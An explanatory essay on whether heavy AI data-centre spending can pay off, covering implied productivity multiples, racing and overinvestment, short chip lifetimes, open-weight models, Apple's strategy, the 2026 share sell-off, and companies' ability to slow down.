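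The calculation starts with the equipment the companies already had. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so a company must spend that much annually to maintain its stock. If the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 was all for replacement, their stock was worth $620 billion. In the model, the stock worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by *m*, the companies want equipment worth $620 billion times *m*.

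After a year of wear they have 465 left, so they buy 620*m* − 465 in the first year. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, which adds another 465*m*. Wachter and Wachter set the total equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027:

1,085*m* − 465 = 2,452, so *m* ≈ 2.7.

The investment therefore breaks even if productivity in the AI sector, not the whole economy, has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. With no further jumps, this would add about 5 per cent to American output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter stress that their estimate reflects what managers believe. Managers may be wrong, as they were about fibre.

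The estimate also assumes that companies invest to produce more. Suppose a cloud company earns 100 a year and expects to lose all of it to rivals unless it builds new data centres. It would pay up to 100 a year for data centres that added nothing to total output. The estimate would treat this defensive spending as a sign of higher productivity.

Wachter and Wachter recognise that companies may build too much when each hopes to win a larger share of the same market. They repeat the calculation for each company separately and still find large jumps, from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. But separating the companies doesn't solve the problem, because each company's own spending may be partly defensive.

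*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives a rough estimate of overinvestment when firms compete for a few dominant positions. In its model, they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much where demand responds less to price. Removing that excess from the spending gives a much smaller productivity jump.

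| Actual spending compared with the efficient level | Spending left to explain, billions of dollars | Implied productivity multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2,452 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 times | 1,635 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 817 | 1.2 |

The two models make different assumptions, so the lower rows are only illustrations. The true jump could also be larger than 2.7 if cautious managers or companies protecting a monopoly invest less than the technology justifies.

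### Chips that age in years

Railway track from the 1880s was still useful forty years later, whereas Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, and Wachter and Wachter assume four.

This matters because chips and related equipment make up most of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for buildings and power connections. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), such an investment pays off only if each year's AI revenue covers the running costs, a return on the capital invested, and the capital expenditure divided by the useful life of the assets.

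Suppose the buildings and power connections last 30 years and investors require a return of 10 per cent a year.

| Life of the computing equipment | Revenue needed each year, before running costs |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.7 billion |
| 4 years | $2.3 billion |
| 6 years | $1.8 billion |
| 30 years, like the buildings | $1.1 billion |

A company that needs AI data centres therefore has to keep paying for them. In 2024 Pichai reassured investors that any excess infrastructure would have a long useful life. That is true of the buildings but much less true of the chips.

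The condition counts only AI revenue, so it leaves out any existing business that the investment protects, much like the cash-flow analyses that Christensen and his co-authors criticised. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* accepts that cloud companies' spending is partly defensive but warns that such spending can still destroy value.

Short-lived chips also make it easier to start late, because rivals that bought chips in 2024 will soon have to replace them. Catching up on electricity may be harder, since grid connections and permits can take several years. A cautious company might therefore secure sites and power early and put off buying chips.

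Waiting for a bust is less promising than it was with fibre. Kshirsagar argues that a failed data centre full of two-year-old chips would be worth little, so new companies could not build on it as internet companies built on cheap cables. The buildings and power connections would still be useful, but they account for only about a third of a data centre's cost.

### Suppliers that also sell applications

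Railways, power companies and telephone companies mostly did not compete with their customers. Kshirsagar thinks AI suppliers will, and that they may therefore keep much more of the gains. Microsoft and Google sell office software as well as the AI that competing software firms use. They can also see which customers use AI heavily and for what kinds of task, and could copy the most successful products.

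He adds that customers now rent the intelligence in their products. Netflix ran its service with its own code on Amazon's computers, but a company that sells an AI legal assistant may depend on its supplier's model for most of what the product does.

If Kshirsagar is right, builders have a better reason to invest than railway companies did, and adopters take a greater risk by depending on those builders. He also points out that no regulator caps what AI suppliers charge for each use. But charging by use will not bring large profits if customers can easily switch suppliers, and several large companies sell similar services.

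Kshirsagar describes the market as a set of coalitions in which each AI developer depends on one cloud company, as OpenAI does on Microsoft. This description has become less accurate. Wachter and Wachter base part of their forecast for Amazon's 2027 spending on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of computing with Amazon's chips. If developers can divide their business between suppliers, each supplier has less power over them.

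### Open-weight models and better training methods

Kshirsagar's main reason for hope is open-weight AI, meaning models whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run them. In December 2026, the best of these, mostly from Chinese companies, were some months behind the best closed models.

A short lead makes it harder for a developer to recover its costs. Suppose a company spends 10 to develop a model that earns 1 a month until a free model matches it. With a two-year lead it earns 24, but with a six-month lead it earns only 6, less than it spent. When the lead is short, an adopter loses little by waiting, because it can soon use something similar without paying the developer.

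Open-weight models could reduce developers' profits from selling AI models while keeping up demand for data centres, because many users will rent computers to run the free models.

Better training methods also weaken the link between spending and results, because they get more capability from the same amount of computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that such algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. He also said that outside estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

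If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, a company that waits two years needs only a quarter as much. This resembles the fibre boom, when engineers increased the capacity of each strand while companies were still laying more fibre. Owners of data centres could end up with far more capacity than they can sell at a good price.

But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. Companies also need computing to serve their users, and people may use much more AI if it becomes cheaper. His statement is better evidence that a company can train a leading model without the largest possible budget than that the new data centres will go unused.

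### Apple's smaller bill

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* calls Apple a notable exception among large companies because its AI spending has not jumped as the heavy spenders' has. Apple's annual reports show that its capital expenditure rose from about $10.7 billion in the 2022 financial year to $12.7 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Meta's rose from $31 billion to $72 billion.

Apple's revenue grew by about 6 per cent in the 2025 financial year. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the next version of Apple's own models, including those behind its voice assistant, Siri. Like General Electric and the drug companies before it, Apple is relying on its hold over customers while others pay for the early experiments.

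This shows that a large technology company could go several years without building on the scale of its peers, but Amazon and Microsoft might not have been able to do the same. They sell computing, and a cloud customer who can't get enough of it may go to a competitor. Apple sells devices, so it needs good AI but not necessarily its own data centres.

Apple's choice also depends on other companies' spending. It can buy a model because Google built one, and Google could later charge more or keep its best features for its own phones. AI could also eventually make people less attached to their phones, which would weaken the asset that protects Apple.

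### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026) that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

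*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors were worried about the financing of AI, the returns on it, and the chance that the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Only the worry about returns concerns whether the spending will be profitable.

Reactions to individual companies were mixed too. Luo reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 9 per cent after the market closed on October 28. The company had spent more cash than it brought in for the second quarter in a row, but its revenue and profit had also missed forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose by almost 3 per cent the same evening, although its capital expenditure had more than doubled in a year. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 13 per cent after it said when its spending would fall and its cash flow would recover.

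Falling prices mean that investors became less confident or wanted a higher return for the risk, but we can't infer from them what the companies would have been worth without the investment. Shares in British railways also collapsed after the boom of the 1830s, but patient investors still did well.

### Whether any company can afford to slow down

People who say that no AI company can risk slowing down usually mean that its rivals would get ahead. This can be true of each company even if the group is spending too much, as in the earlier example of two firms buying ordering systems. In *The AI investment race*, firms also rush to commit money early for a head start, which makes a bust more likely.

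Companies that can't slow down on their own might be able to do so together. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It finds that the choice between speed and safety depends partly on market structure and on the rules companies face. In a UChicago Harris article about the paper, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can therefore call for limits while spending billions without contradicting itself.

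Existing contracts also make it expensive to slow down. Alphabet's October filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Some companies are paying for the option to withdraw. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta will rent its Hyperion data centre under a series of four-year leases and can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves and the property then sells for less than a guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this arrangement adds more than $5 billion in interest compared with ordinary borrowing. Meta may have accepted that cost mainly to keep the debt off its balance sheet, but the leases also suggest that it wants to be able to stop.

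Microsoft recently cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports. Revenue at Azure, its cloud service, still grew by 48 per cent in the third quarter, up from 43 per cent in the second. This is weak evidence that a short delay does no harm, because most of that growth came from data centres that were already running, and any lost sales would appear later.

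In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. At least one leading company therefore judged a short delay acceptable, which contradicts the strictest form of the claim.

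Six weeks is too short to show whether Anthropic judged correctly, because customers have not yet had time to leave for a rival with a newer model. The company is also continuing its smaller-scale research, which may preserve much of its position if better methods matter as much as Kaplan says. A year without a new model would be a harder test, but the result would still apply mainly to developers, because a company can postpone a training run without cancelling a data centre.
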